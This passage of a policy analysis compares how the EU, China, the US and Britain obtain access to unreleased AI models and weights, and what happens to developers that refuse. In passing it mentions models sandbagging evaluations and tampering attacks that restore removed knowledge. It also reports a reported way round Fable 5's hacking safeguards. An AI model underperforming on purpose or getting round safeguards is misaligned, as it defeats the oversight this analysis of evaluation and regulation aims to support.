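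Even if the Commission won on all of these points, a developer could avoid disclosure by cutting off its European staff's access to the model. The AI Office would then lose its claim to see it. Cutting off access would do a large American company little harm, although its engineers in Dublin would lose their best tool. A rule that depends on where employees work also gives companies a reason to move them out of Europe.

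### China, the United States and Britain

China's rule is easier to apply. Article 2 of the 2023 Interim Measures exempts companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The makers of Lychee, the imaginary chatbot, could therefore use an unfiled model for all their internal work without breaking the filing rules. The same boundary applies to foreign developers, so an American company operating from abroad comes under the Measures only if it serves the public in mainland China.

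The Chinese and European systems therefore cover different parts of a model's life before its public launch.

| Stage | EU AI Act | China's generative AI filing |
|---|---|---|
| In training or under test | Probably exempt, apart from early notice of systemic-risk models | Exempt |
| At work inside the company | Disputed | Exempt |
| With selected business customers | Covered if any of them is in the EU | Sometimes covered |
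| Ready for public launch | Signatories submit a Model Report by the launch date | Company files, and officials appear to test the service |

China's powers are clearly stronger just before launch, because the CAC can ask for changes before the developer starts selling the model and the AI Office usually cannot. But the CAC has no filing procedure for models that stay in-house, whereas the AI Office can at least argue that its powers cover them.

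The American and British agreements are voluntary, so they can cover any model a developer agrees to share. CAISI has tested unreleased models, and AISI got access to Mythos Preview without waiting for a public launch. In practice, the voluntary systems have given governments better access to unreleased models than either law has.

But they depend on the developer seeing some benefit. A company about to launch a model has good reason to want a second opinion, since it would rather have the government find a flaw privately than have customers find it after launch. A company that uses a model only to build other models has less to gain from showing it to anyone, and may also regard it as its most valuable secret.

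The US executive order of June 2026 has a similar limit. Its 30-day access period counts back from a planned release to trusted partners, so it never begins if a company plans no release. The framework under the order might deal with such models, but it has not been published.

American states have addressed in-house models more directly than the EU. California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. Computing power used to retrain a model also counts towards the law's threshold. According to 张颖, Illinois's law covers development, but the main disclosure duties in these state laws still begin at deployment.

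Of the federal proposals, the SAFE AI Act addresses unreleased models most directly, because its evaluators would test a model before the developer's own staff could start using it. Officials would also avoid the dispute in Europe over whether giving a model to engineers in Dublin counts as putting it on the market.

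## Do the powers reach model weights?

The European Commission can order a developer to give it access to a model's weights, under a regulation it adopted in July 2026. The AI Act, the higher law, does not mention weights in its article on access. Developers objected before the regulation was final, and one may yet ask a court to set aside the provision on weights.

### How weights got into the rules

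Article 92 of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, allows access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It also requires the Commission to write detailed rules for evaluations. The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April.

CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft regulation, says developers might have to provide access to their source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site that quoted the draft at length, focused more on a clause giving officials every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The draft also required developers to provide access in a "timely and effective manner", according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation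 closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

The final text keeps nearly all of this.

| Subject | March draft | July regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, source code and hosting infrastructure | Listed | Listed |
| System state | Officials may inspect and modify it | Officials may inspect and modify it |
| Employees' access | All levels that employees have | All levels that employees have, "but is not limited to" these |
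| Link to the purpose of the test | No general test of necessity | Access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives |
| Logging | Developer may have to disable and remove it | Developer may have to disable it |
| Speed | Timely and effective | Without undue delay and within a set time limit |

The revised clause on employees is broader than the draft. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, had complained that the draft set a different standard for every company, since one developer might let 500 engineers use the weights and another only five. Under the new wording, which is surely not the fix the association wanted, a developer cannot reduce the Commission's access by restricting its own staff's access.

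The final text links the depth of access to the purpose of the test, as critics had asked. BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, had objected that the draft lacked this link, and wanted access limited to what was "necessary and proportionate". The final text's word, "appropriate", is looser, but it gives a company a basis for objecting if officials ask for weights to answer a question that an API could settle.

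BSA also tried and failed to have every reference to outside access to weights deleted. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), from another technology trade association, called the draft's access "unlimited" and proposed APIs as the preferred method, with deeper access as a last resort. Even the draft required the Commission to specify in each decision what it wanted, so "unlimited" was an exaggeration. Like the draft, the final text doesn't rank the methods, so officials don't have to try an API first.

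By contrast, Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, welcomed the list on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. He thought naming weights would spare the Commission long legal battles over what it could ask for. He also wanted the regulation to guarantee access to versions of a model without its safeguards, and evaluation periods long enough for a complex model. The final text does not expressly guarantee either, though officials could ask for both in a particular decision.

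### Whether the Commission could add them

The EU treaties let the Commission fill in the details of a law. In *Parliament v Commission* (2014), a case about a European network of employment services, the EU's Court of Justice held that these implementing rules must serve the law's general aims, be necessary or appropriate for carrying it out, and not supplement or amend it. So a court would have to decide whether a rule covering weights fills in a detail of the access that Article 92 already grants or adds a new kind of access.

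The Commission has a good textual argument that its powers reach model weights. The phrase "including source code" gives an example, so it doesn't limit access to source code. Article 92 also grants access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and since a model consists mainly of its weights, it would be strange if that access excluded them. The committee of member states that votes on such rules also supported the regulation, which helps the Commission politically but doesn't bind a judge.

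A developer could reply that Article 92 grants access to a model *through* means and tools, such as an API, and that the weights are the model itself rather than a means of reaching it.

It could also argue that lawmakers would have mentioned weights in Article 92 if they had meant to include them, as they did in Annex VII of the Act. That annex lets the independent bodies that certify certain high-risk AI systems, chiefly biometric ones, see a trained model's "relevant parameters", or weights, but only on a reasoned request and after all other reasonable means of checking have failed.

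But the annex also helps the Commission, because it shows that lawmakers had no objection in principle to outsiders seeing weights. It would be odd to let a private certifier examine the weights of a face-recognition system but deny the EU's own regulator access to those of a model that breaks into companies' computer systems.

Neither trade association directly argued that the weights clause was unlawful. CCIA Europe warned that an implementing regulation cannot go beyond the Act, but it was writing about the power to order emergency measures against a model. BSA questioned the legal basis of the access list in general terms but focused mostly on security and trade secrets.

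The Commission probably has the better case, at least for inspecting weights where they are stored. The argument will most likely reach a court when a developer challenges the Commission's first decision to request weights, because the developer can then ask EU judges to disregard a regulation as unlawful.

### Inspecting and copying

The regulation allows "access to model weights" and leaves open whether officials may take a copy away.

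The Act distinguishes access from copying in at least one place. Article 78, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, covers confidentiality and includes a passage on police, immigration and asylum authorities that build their own high-risk AI systems. These authorities keep the technical documentation on their premises, and inspectors must be able to "access the documentation or obtain a copy thereof". If access already included copying, the words "or obtain a copy thereof" would be unnecessary. A developer's lawyer could argue from this that a power of access doesn't include a power to copy, but the argument would rest on a rule about documentation held by these authorities.

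The Commission could cite the clause on employees in response. If some of a company's engineers can download the weights, officials entitled to the same access could claim the right to download them too. Article 78 also requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it, so the Act's drafters evidently expected authorities to hold some data.

Another part of Article 78 is a more serious obstacle to copying, because it lets authorities request only data that is "strictly necessary" for their work. If officials can run their experiment on the developer's machines, they will struggle to show that they need a copy of the weights. They might succeed if they had caught the developer substituting a safer model during tests, or if the company was about to delete the version that caused an accident.

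The duty to delete also makes a copy much less attractive to a regulator, because it would need a continuing purpose to keep an old version.

A regulator that obtained a model's weights would also need expensive hardware to run them. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model unveiled in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the file is 2.8 terabytes. A regulator would need 15 specialised processors with 192 gigabytes of memory each just to load it, and more to run thousands of tests at a useful speed. Officials who visit the developer can use its hardware instead, which gives an office as small as the EU's a reason to prefer visits.

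With no access decision reported so far, no developer has yet had to take a position on any of this in public.

### What testers learn from deeper access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024), the best-known academic case for deep access, argues that testers who can use a model's weights and internal calculations can run stronger attacks on it, understand it better and fine-tune it. At the time, most outside testers could only send prompts and read the replies.

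Casper also worked on the taxonomy by Charnock and colleagues, who found two years later that outsiders were still often in that position. They surveyed companies' evaluation reports and the research literature and consulted experts, but ran no experiments, so their paper is better evidence of what each kind of access makes possible than of how much difference that access makes.

Grey-box access is the easiest kind to underrate. A tester with black-box access who wants to know how often a model gives a dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question might ask it 1,000 times and count 30 dangerous answers, but another 1,000 tries might give 22 or 38. If the developer also shows her the model's log-probabilities, the scores it uses to pick each next word, she can read the 3 percent rate directly from them.

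White-box access also provides gradients, which show how a small change in the model's calculations would change its output. A tester trying to break a safeguard can use gradients to guide the search for a successful attack, whereas a black-box tester has to guess which wordings might work.

Charnock and colleagues combine these with the amount of information a tester gets about the model, and propose three levels. They match the levels to three phrases the EU's code of practice uses for adequate testing.

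| Proposed level | What the tester gets | When it might suit | Phrase in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, minimal information | Minor updates, or models with low systemic risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box access, substantial information | Models that are significantly more capable than the last | "State of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box access, comprehensive information | Step changes in capability, or when a launch depends on the result | "More innovative" |

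This is a sensible way to ration deep access, and the Commission could use it when deciding what is "appropriate" under the regulation. It is circular in that officials may need deep access to find out that a model is a step change, but developers' own test results would usually give them a first indication.

Time matters as well, since a tester could easily learn more from a month with a good API than from three days with the weights. Apollo Research and the British institute, AISI, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest outside evaluations in the taxonomy last more than 20 business days.

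As experimental evidence, Charnock and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Che and others, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. Che's team attacked open-weight models from which researchers had tried to remove harmful knowledge. Five of the attacks changed only the input, as a user could, and six tampered with the model's activations or weights.

The success of the tampering attacks predicted how well new input attacks would do, and tended to overstate it, which is the safer error for a regulator. It also took at most 16 steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights, to undo the best methods for removing knowledge. A regulator with only API access might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The models were much smaller than today's best, so the number 16 won't carry over, but the difference between hiding knowledge and removing it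 probably will.

Uuk relies on a different example, METR's April 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3. METR had little information about the model and warned that its method was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning that the model could have underperformed on purpose without METR noticing. Uuk concludes that testers could not have caught this without seeing the model's internal reasoning. That is a fair argument for access to the chain of thought, which a developer can show through an API, but a weaker one for access to weights.

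### An API test and a fine-tuning test

Suppose officials want to know how well a closed model finds software flaws. They have 200 practice programs, each with one known flaw.

The officials start with the ordinary API. The model refuses to examine 150 of the 200 programs and finds 10 flaws in the other 50. Its score is 5 percent, but its real ability would be 80 percent if it could have solved every program it refused. The officials have therefore learned something about what the company's customers can do with the model, but very little about what the model is capable of.

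Next they ask for a version without refusals, still through an API. It tries all 200 programs and finds 70 flaws, or 35 percent.

Finally, they fine-tune a private version of the model on worked solutions to 1,000 exercises that are not in the test. It now finds 90 flaws, or 45 percent.

The new model may have improved because the training brought out a skill it already had, or because the training taught it a new one. To find out which, the officials give the same training to an older model that nobody considers dangerous. The older model improves from 24 flaws to 36, a gain of 6 percentage points, compared with 10 for the new model. So the training probably accounts for a good part of the new model's improvement, although a more capable model may also learn more from the same training.

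In this example, the version without refusals revealed most of what the officials needed, and fine-tuning added a modest amount. With a model whose developer had tried to remove its hacking knowledge, like those in Che's study, the version without refusals might still find almost nothing, and fine-tuning might restore the skill in an afternoon.

The relevant figure depends on who might misuse the model. A criminal with a customer account gets a result between the first and the second, depending on how well he can get around the refusals. A criminal who has stolen or downloaded the weights can get the third.

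Even the fine-tuning test doesn't require anyone to move the weights. Officials can upload their training examples, and the developer's servers can train the private version. The developer might see the examples, or its filters might reject them as dangerous. The Commission's powers over logging and obstructive constraints would help with these problems.

### Theft, secrets and Article 78

BSA's strongest objection is that the weights could be stolen. It cites a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute, that lists 38 distinct ways to steal a developer's weights, and says that both states and organised criminals want them. Keeping a second copy in Brussels would give thieves another target.

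It also argues that the rules contradict each other, because the AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to protect them against theft, while the Commission wants to give outsiders access to them. These requirements are largely compatible, since a bank also has to guard its vault and open it to inspectors. But the argument has some force against letting outsiders copy the models, because bank inspectors leave the gold in the vault.

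According to BSA, the code of practice does not require companies to give outside evaluators the weights, and the regulation should have stayed consistent with it. But the code sets out what companies promise to evaluators they have chosen themselves. A regulator investigating a company it distrusts may reasonably need more access.

Article 78 addresses some of these worries by requiring everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets and intellectual property. Authorities must also have "adequate and effective" cybersecurity and delete data they no longer need. Article 3 of the European Commission's regulation extends these security and deletion duties to outside experts. It also binds them to the EU treaty's rule on professional secrecy, which still applies to officials after they leave their posts.

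CCIA Europe had asked for a detailed cybersecurity provision modelled on EU data protection law, and for mandatory security protocols that the Commission would verify before appointing an expert. The final regulation sets no standard for experts' security protocols beyond "adequate", which is vague given that foreign intelligence services would like to have the model weights.

The association also wanted to stop one expert from evaluating several competing developers. The regulation does not forbid this, and a ban would be impractical because so few people are qualified. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge the risk that an evaluator will unintentionally carry know-how from one company to another, but deleting files would not remove that risk because the expert would still remember how a rival solved a problem.

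These rules deal better with misuse by officials than with theft from them. An expert who sold a developer's secrets would be breaking the law, and the threat of punishment should deter most people, but it won't deter a foreign spy. The EU must pay for damage that its institutions unlawfully cause, but compensation would not make a leaked model secret again.

BSA's point about precedent is harder to answer. If a developer shows its weights to the EU, governments with weaker security or worse intentions may demand the same. The EU would not be alone in setting this precedent, since the Hawley-Blumenthal bill in the US Senate had already listed weights among the things officials could demand. Developers may also worry about another paragraph of Article 78, which allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary and under a confidentiality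 agreement. The paragraph does not exclude weights, though it is hard to imagine why sending them abroad would be necessary.

### Inspecting weights without moving them

The two sides are closer than their submissions suggest. BSA accepts "secure execution environments that preserve developer custody", and nearly all the tests that Uuk wants could be run in one. They still disagree about who should control that environment.

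The simplest version is a physical room at the developer's offices, with screened visitors, escorts and no wireless connections. Other industries already inspect sensitive material this way. Charnock and colleagues add accounts that expire automatically and permissions limited to the task at hand.

A special API for internal tests also keeps the weights on the developer's servers, but researchers have shown that an outsider can work out details of a model's size and architecture from the log-probabilities the API returns. A developer would not want a rival to learn those details, but the rival would still have to train its own model.

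A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that runs an agreed program on material from two parties without showing either party the other's material. The developer would put in the weights, the Commission would put in its test questions, and only the results would come out. For now, everyone involved has to be online at the same time, and according to Charnock and colleagues, such tools probably need to become more efficient before companies can use them reliably on very large models.

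A separate problem is knowing which model the developer has shown the inspectors. Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually let a company prove mathematically that a result came from a particular set of weights without revealing them. Until that is practical, officials could ask for a digital fingerprint of the model file on the first day of the inspection and check it again on the last.

BSA objected to the power to turn off logs because, without them, a developer can't verify that officials used the weights only for the stated purpose. It proposed a logging method that both sides would agree on, and CCIA Europe suggested controlled environments that keep the logs running. As a compromise, the developer could measure how much data leaves the machine without recording what officials do on it. A page of notes would fit easily within a limit of one gigabyte a day, but copying a model the size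 of Kimi K3 at that rate would take more than seven years.

Hosting is another difficulty, because many developers run their models on other companies' cloud servers. BSA warned that a developer may have no right to let the Commission into those servers. It asked for access to be limited to infrastructure that the developer owns or controls, but the final text has no such limit. An official could therefore seek access to a data centre under a valid decision that its owner had never received.

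The Commission may settle some of these details in advance. The Next Web reported in July that the Commission had promised a "blueprint for structured access" after the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Mythos. A standard design for the room would also help developers, who could build it before an order came.

### Weights under the other arrangements

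In China, the attachments to a generative AI filing don't include the weights, and the officials who test a chatbot before launch appear to use ordinary accounts. After launch, an inspector could argue that the "necessary" technical support under Article 19 includes access to a machine that holds the model, but outsiders can't tell whether any inspector has tried.

The American agreements are unpublished, so it is unknown whether they cover weights. Developers are willing to give CAISI models with reduced safeguards, but they can do so without handing over weights, by hosting the models themselves and offering access through a private API. Classified testing is a better reason to suspect that some weights have left developers' control, although the tests could have run on secure machines that the developer controlled.

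In Britain, it is also unclear whether developers have shared model weights. Google DeepMind's promise of "priority technical access" could mean anything from early API access to a copy of the weights. Anthropic trusted AISI enough to give it a model without safeguards, but that doesn't establish where the model was running.

An agreement could in principle provide more access than the EU's regulation, since a developer may consent to hand over a copy of its model that no law could force it to surrender. The developer would have to trust the laboratory's security and discretion.

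### Open-weight models

Officials don't need legal powers to get the weights of a model that anyone can download, as CAISI's and AISI's tests of Chinese models showed.

A tester with downloaded weights can run the whole fine-tuning experiment in private and repeat it whenever someone invents a better attack. In that respect, a British or American official can learn more about a Chinese open-weight model than about a closed model whose developer has signed an agreement, unless the agreement includes fine-tuning.

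The download usually omits the training data, the developer's own test results and unreleased versions of the model, so the Commission would still have to request them. It also doesn't show how the developer's hosted service behaves, since the service may have filters that the downloaded model lacks. The regulation's clause on hosting infrastructure makes little sense for a model that, as BSA points out, may be running in thousands of places unknown to its developer.

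Officials cannot download an open-weight model before its release, when the fine-tuning test is most useful. Until then, they need an order or the developer's consent, as they would for a closed model.

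## What happens to a developer that refuses?

The European Commission has not yet ordered a developer to give it access to a model, so the AI Act's penalties for refusing are untested. Chinese regulators have enforced their rules more often, mostly against small companies that never filed. The United States has no law requiring disclosure, but it took the most drastic step against a leading developer, which had already let the government test its model.

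### The fine in Article 101

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model for breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request for information (or giving a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer), failing to take a measure under Article 93, or failing to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, so a company that missed a deadline because its data centre flooded would have a defence.

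The maximum fine for all four violations is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. The official text sets no lower maximum for companies that ignore a request for information or refuse access, although Christoph, writing three months before the powers began, gives one of 1 percent or €7.5 million. Christoph may have taken those figures from Article 99, which applies them to companies that give misleading information to national authorities.

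The mistake matters because a lower maximum fine for refusing access would give developers a reason to refuse. Christoph puts 3 percent of the annual turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. If the maximum for refusing access were only 1 percent, Alphabet would risk roughly €3 billion by keeping officials out and €9 billion by letting them find a serious breach. The actual text sets the same 3 percent maximum for both.

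The €15 million figure applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. For a start-up with an annual turnover of €30 million, that is half a year's turnover. The text refers to the provider's turnover and leaves open whether a parent company's turnover counts. This could make a large difference to xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the amount proportionate. It must also consider any commitments the company made under the code of practice or to settle an earlier case. A company that kept its commitments would presumably pay less. One that signed the code, promised evaluators adequate access and then refused it to the Commission might get little leniency.

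### From refusal to payment

Before fining a company, the European Commission must send it the preliminary findings and hear its side. The Commission's implementing regulation gives the company at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. The company may see the documents mentioned in the findings, with other firms' secrets blacked out. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the company has named in advance may read the unredacted file.

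The regulation sets no deadline for the Commission's own decision, and enforcement under the nearest precedent has been slow. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. According to Christoph, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission issued its first fine under that law, €120 million against X, in December 2025. At that speed, a developer could have retired the disputed model before paying a fine.

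Interim measures are much faster. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings, and it can keep a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the provider appears at first examination to have broken the Act. A refusal to give access might be enough for that finding. The Commission would still have to show the urgent risk. That is difficult without access to the model, so it would probably rely on an incident report or another government's tests.

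A developer would almost certainly challenge an interim order in court. Article 101 requires the Commission to write procedural rules for cases that may end in a fine. That is a weak basis for a power to ban a model before such a case has opened. CCIA Europe raised this objection to the draft.

Waiting is a poor way to avoid a fine, because the Commission has five years to impose one, and if a refusal continues, the five years begin only when it ends. If a developer refuses access in March 2027 and gives in a year later, the Commission has until March 2033 to fine it. Any formal step in the investigation, even an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years, so a new request for information in January 2030 would move the deadline to January 2035. The outer limit is ten years, or March 2038 in this case, plus any time the dispute spends in court. Once a fine is final, the Commission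 has five more years to collect it.

A developer can appeal a fine to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The risk of an increase should discourage developers from appealing lenient fines.

### What the Commission cannot do

The Commission may demand access to the servers that host a model, but the regulation does not let its officials enter a developer's premises to get it. In competition cases, Commission inspectors can arrive at a company's offices unannounced and copy its records. If the developer of a general-purpose model refuses access, the AI Office can fine it but has no equivalent power of inspection.

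The Commission probably cannot impose daily penalties, although these would put growing pressure on a company to comply. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" where it lists the factors that set the amount, and the regulation mentions such payments in its rules on time limits. But neither text gives the Commission a power to impose them or sets a daily rate. The Digital Services Act gives the Commission that power and caps the payments at 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day. EU judges generally expect a penalty to have a clear legal basis, so a passing reference is unlikely to satisfy them.

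The Commission can get part of the same effect by considering how long a refusal lasted when it sets the fine. It might also send a second request and fine the company again for ignoring that one. Nobody has tested whether the 3 percent ceiling would apply to each refusal separately.

Refusing access may also prevent the Commission from requiring a developer to reduce a systemic risk, because Article 93 allows this only after an evaluation. The Commission could still use Article 93 to require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, but without an evaluation it would have less evidence to defend that decision in court.

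### Removal from the Chinese market

A Chinese company that refuses to file or to correct a breach risks having its service suspended, which usually matters more than any fine. Under Article 21 of the Interim Measures, available in English in Digital Policy Alert's *China*, officials first look to other laws for penalties, including the Cybersecurity Law. If those laws contain nothing suitable, officials can warn the company, criticise it publicly or give it a deadline to correct the breach. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they suspend the service. For a service provided from abroad, Article 20 directs the CAC to have other bodies take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking the service.

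The Interim Measures set no fine of their own, but the 2022 rules behind the algorithm filing set a maximum fine of 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) for failing to file. If Lychee's makers launched their chatbot without filing and ignored the CAC's orders to stop, they could probably afford the fine but could not survive for long without users.

China has since raised some penalties in its other laws. The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026, with higher fines and a wider reach abroad, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). China Daily reported new fines of up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million), but these are for operators of critical infrastructure whose failures have severe consequences, and few chatbot companies operate such infrastructure. A Chinese commentary by 方禹 adds that the amendment increased companies' liability for failing to cooperate with regulators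 over online content. This is closer to what officials would accuse Lychee's makers of if they turned an inspector away.

The named cases are small. In 2024 the CAC's Chongqing branch found that a local studio with more than ten websites was offering ChatGPT without a safety assessment. Officials summoned the studio's representatives and ordered them to disable access immediately (Feng, *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT*). Separately, Chongqing regulators penalised four AI providers for breaking the generative AI rules and the Cybersecurity Law (MLex, *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations*).

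In spring 2025, Shanghai's regulator ran a campaign against six kinds of violation, including unregistered AI services, and about 2,700 AI agents were taken down, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). That November, it told app stores to remove 54 apps and penalised three websites that had refused to change their practices, according to MLex's *Shanghai tightens AI enforcement, echoing Chinese government's broader crackdown* (2025). Those three are the closest publicly recorded cases to a Chinese AI company refusing an order, although the order may have concerned the sites' content rather than their filing.

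A national campaign followed in April 2026. The CAC put unfiled models first on its list of targets, which also included weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated content. By early July officials had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The CAC gave no breakdown, so the number removed for not filing could be much lower.

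A developer that refuses to file in China now faces checks by app stores as well as by the CAC. Xinhua reports that Huawei added a special review of generative AI filings to its store, and in November Apple gave developers a page for submitting compliance declarations for generative AI apps in mainland China (TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026)).

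No leading Chinese developer is known to have refused an inspection. A company like Alibaba has so many other businesses under Chinese supervision that open refusal is hard to imagine. The authorities might well settle a quieter disagreement privately.

### Leaving an American or British agreement

A developer that stops sharing models with CAISI or AISI breaks no law, and neither body can fine it. A government that wants to penalize refusal has to use other means. Meta and Nvidia have no announced agreement with CAISI, and neither has faced a known penalty for it.

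The mildest consequence of refusing is bad publicity. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety promises when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Four months later, the government signed a memorandum with the company. Anthropic's decision not to submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI also made the news, and the government responded by praising its close collaboration with the company. Bad publicity may worry a developer's staff and its more cautious customers, but British ministers have added little to it.

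Governments can also stop buying from a developer that refuses. On 5 June 2026 a US national security directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because of a similar dispute over terms of use. Neither step punished a company for refusing testing by CAISI, but a developer with government contracts can see that officials might use those contracts to pressure it. Britain is less able to do this with Google DeepMind because their memorandum keeps the company's bids for government work separate.

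Export controls are the strongest form of indirect pressure, and the US government used them a week after that directive.

### The controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 use the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for the general public and has strong safeguards against use for hacking. Anthropic removes some of these safeguards in Mythos 5 for selected organisations. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI and several private organisations helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours in total in the weeks before Fable 5's launch on 9 June 2026. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

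On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, wherever they were, including at Anthropic's own offices in San Francisco, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

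The government believed that someone had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Amazon had raised the problem with officials and that, according to the administration, Anthropic had not taken it seriously. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the controls. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government never published evidence that would let outsiders judge who was right.

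Lutnick had sent an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export needs a licence. The Commerce Department has often used such letters to stop chip companies from supplying particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two legal powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

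Neither legal basis clearly supports the letter. Customers use these models on Anthropic's servers and never receive the weights, and in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised that remote use of software is not an export. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which implies that its sponsors think the department lacks that power now. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner. A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority.

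In the department's defence, Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies. Officials who believed a safeguard had failed also had no statute written for the situation, so they used an existing one.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies and institutions were to get access. Fable 5 remained blocked, presumably because anyone could sign up for it. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and the government did not explain how it had chosen the organisations.

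OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted partners on the same day, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but objected to "the government picking the customers".

The department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had added a safeguard against the technique. It had also agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026).

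### What the episode did to voluntary testing

Anthropic had not refused a test, so the controls did not punish a refusal, but they made a future one much riskier. Anthropic's promise to work with the government on future models is now backed by a licence requirement, which was not true of any agreement with CAISI. Other developers will have noticed this. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI, and they apparently complied without an order.

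CAISI took part in the talks on lifting the controls, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. This has made its position more awkward, because a company will find it harder to be frank with testers who help decide whether it may sell its product.

Cooperation also looks less valuable than it did. Anthropic gave officials early access, apparently got their approval and lost the product three days after launch. A developer could reasonably conclude that passing the government's tests offers little protection. A statute could offer more protection, for instance by requiring officials to present their evidence at a hearing before they block a model they have already tested, or promptly afterwards in an emergency. Anthropic had to comply the same evening, whereas a company facing a fine under the AI Act gets at least 21 days to reply.

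The controls also applied to foreign regulators. Chatham House reports that the EU lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it, which may explain why the EU's cybersecurity agency published nothing about the model. If the US government again required a licence to share a model, and the Commission used the AI Act's new powers to order access to it, an American developer could face a European fine for refusing and American criminal penalties for complying. Article 101 makes no exception for a company obeying foreign law, though the Commission could hardly ignore the conflict when judging what fine was proportionate.

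### Whether the penalties deter

China's penalty works well on companies that want Chinese users, because a blocked service earns nothing, but it doesn't put pressure on other companies. Feng reported that OpenAI was itself cutting off access to its API from mainland China in July 2024, which left little for the CAC to block.

Leaving the EU to avoid a fine would be expensive. A developer that earned 20 percent of its turnover there would lose more than six times the maximum fine in revenue every year. Withholding a single model would cost much less. In July 2024 Meta kept its newest multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. Neither company was defying an order, but a developer that expected one could also withhold its new model, sell its older models in Europe and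 release the new one there a year later, when officials were focused on other matters.

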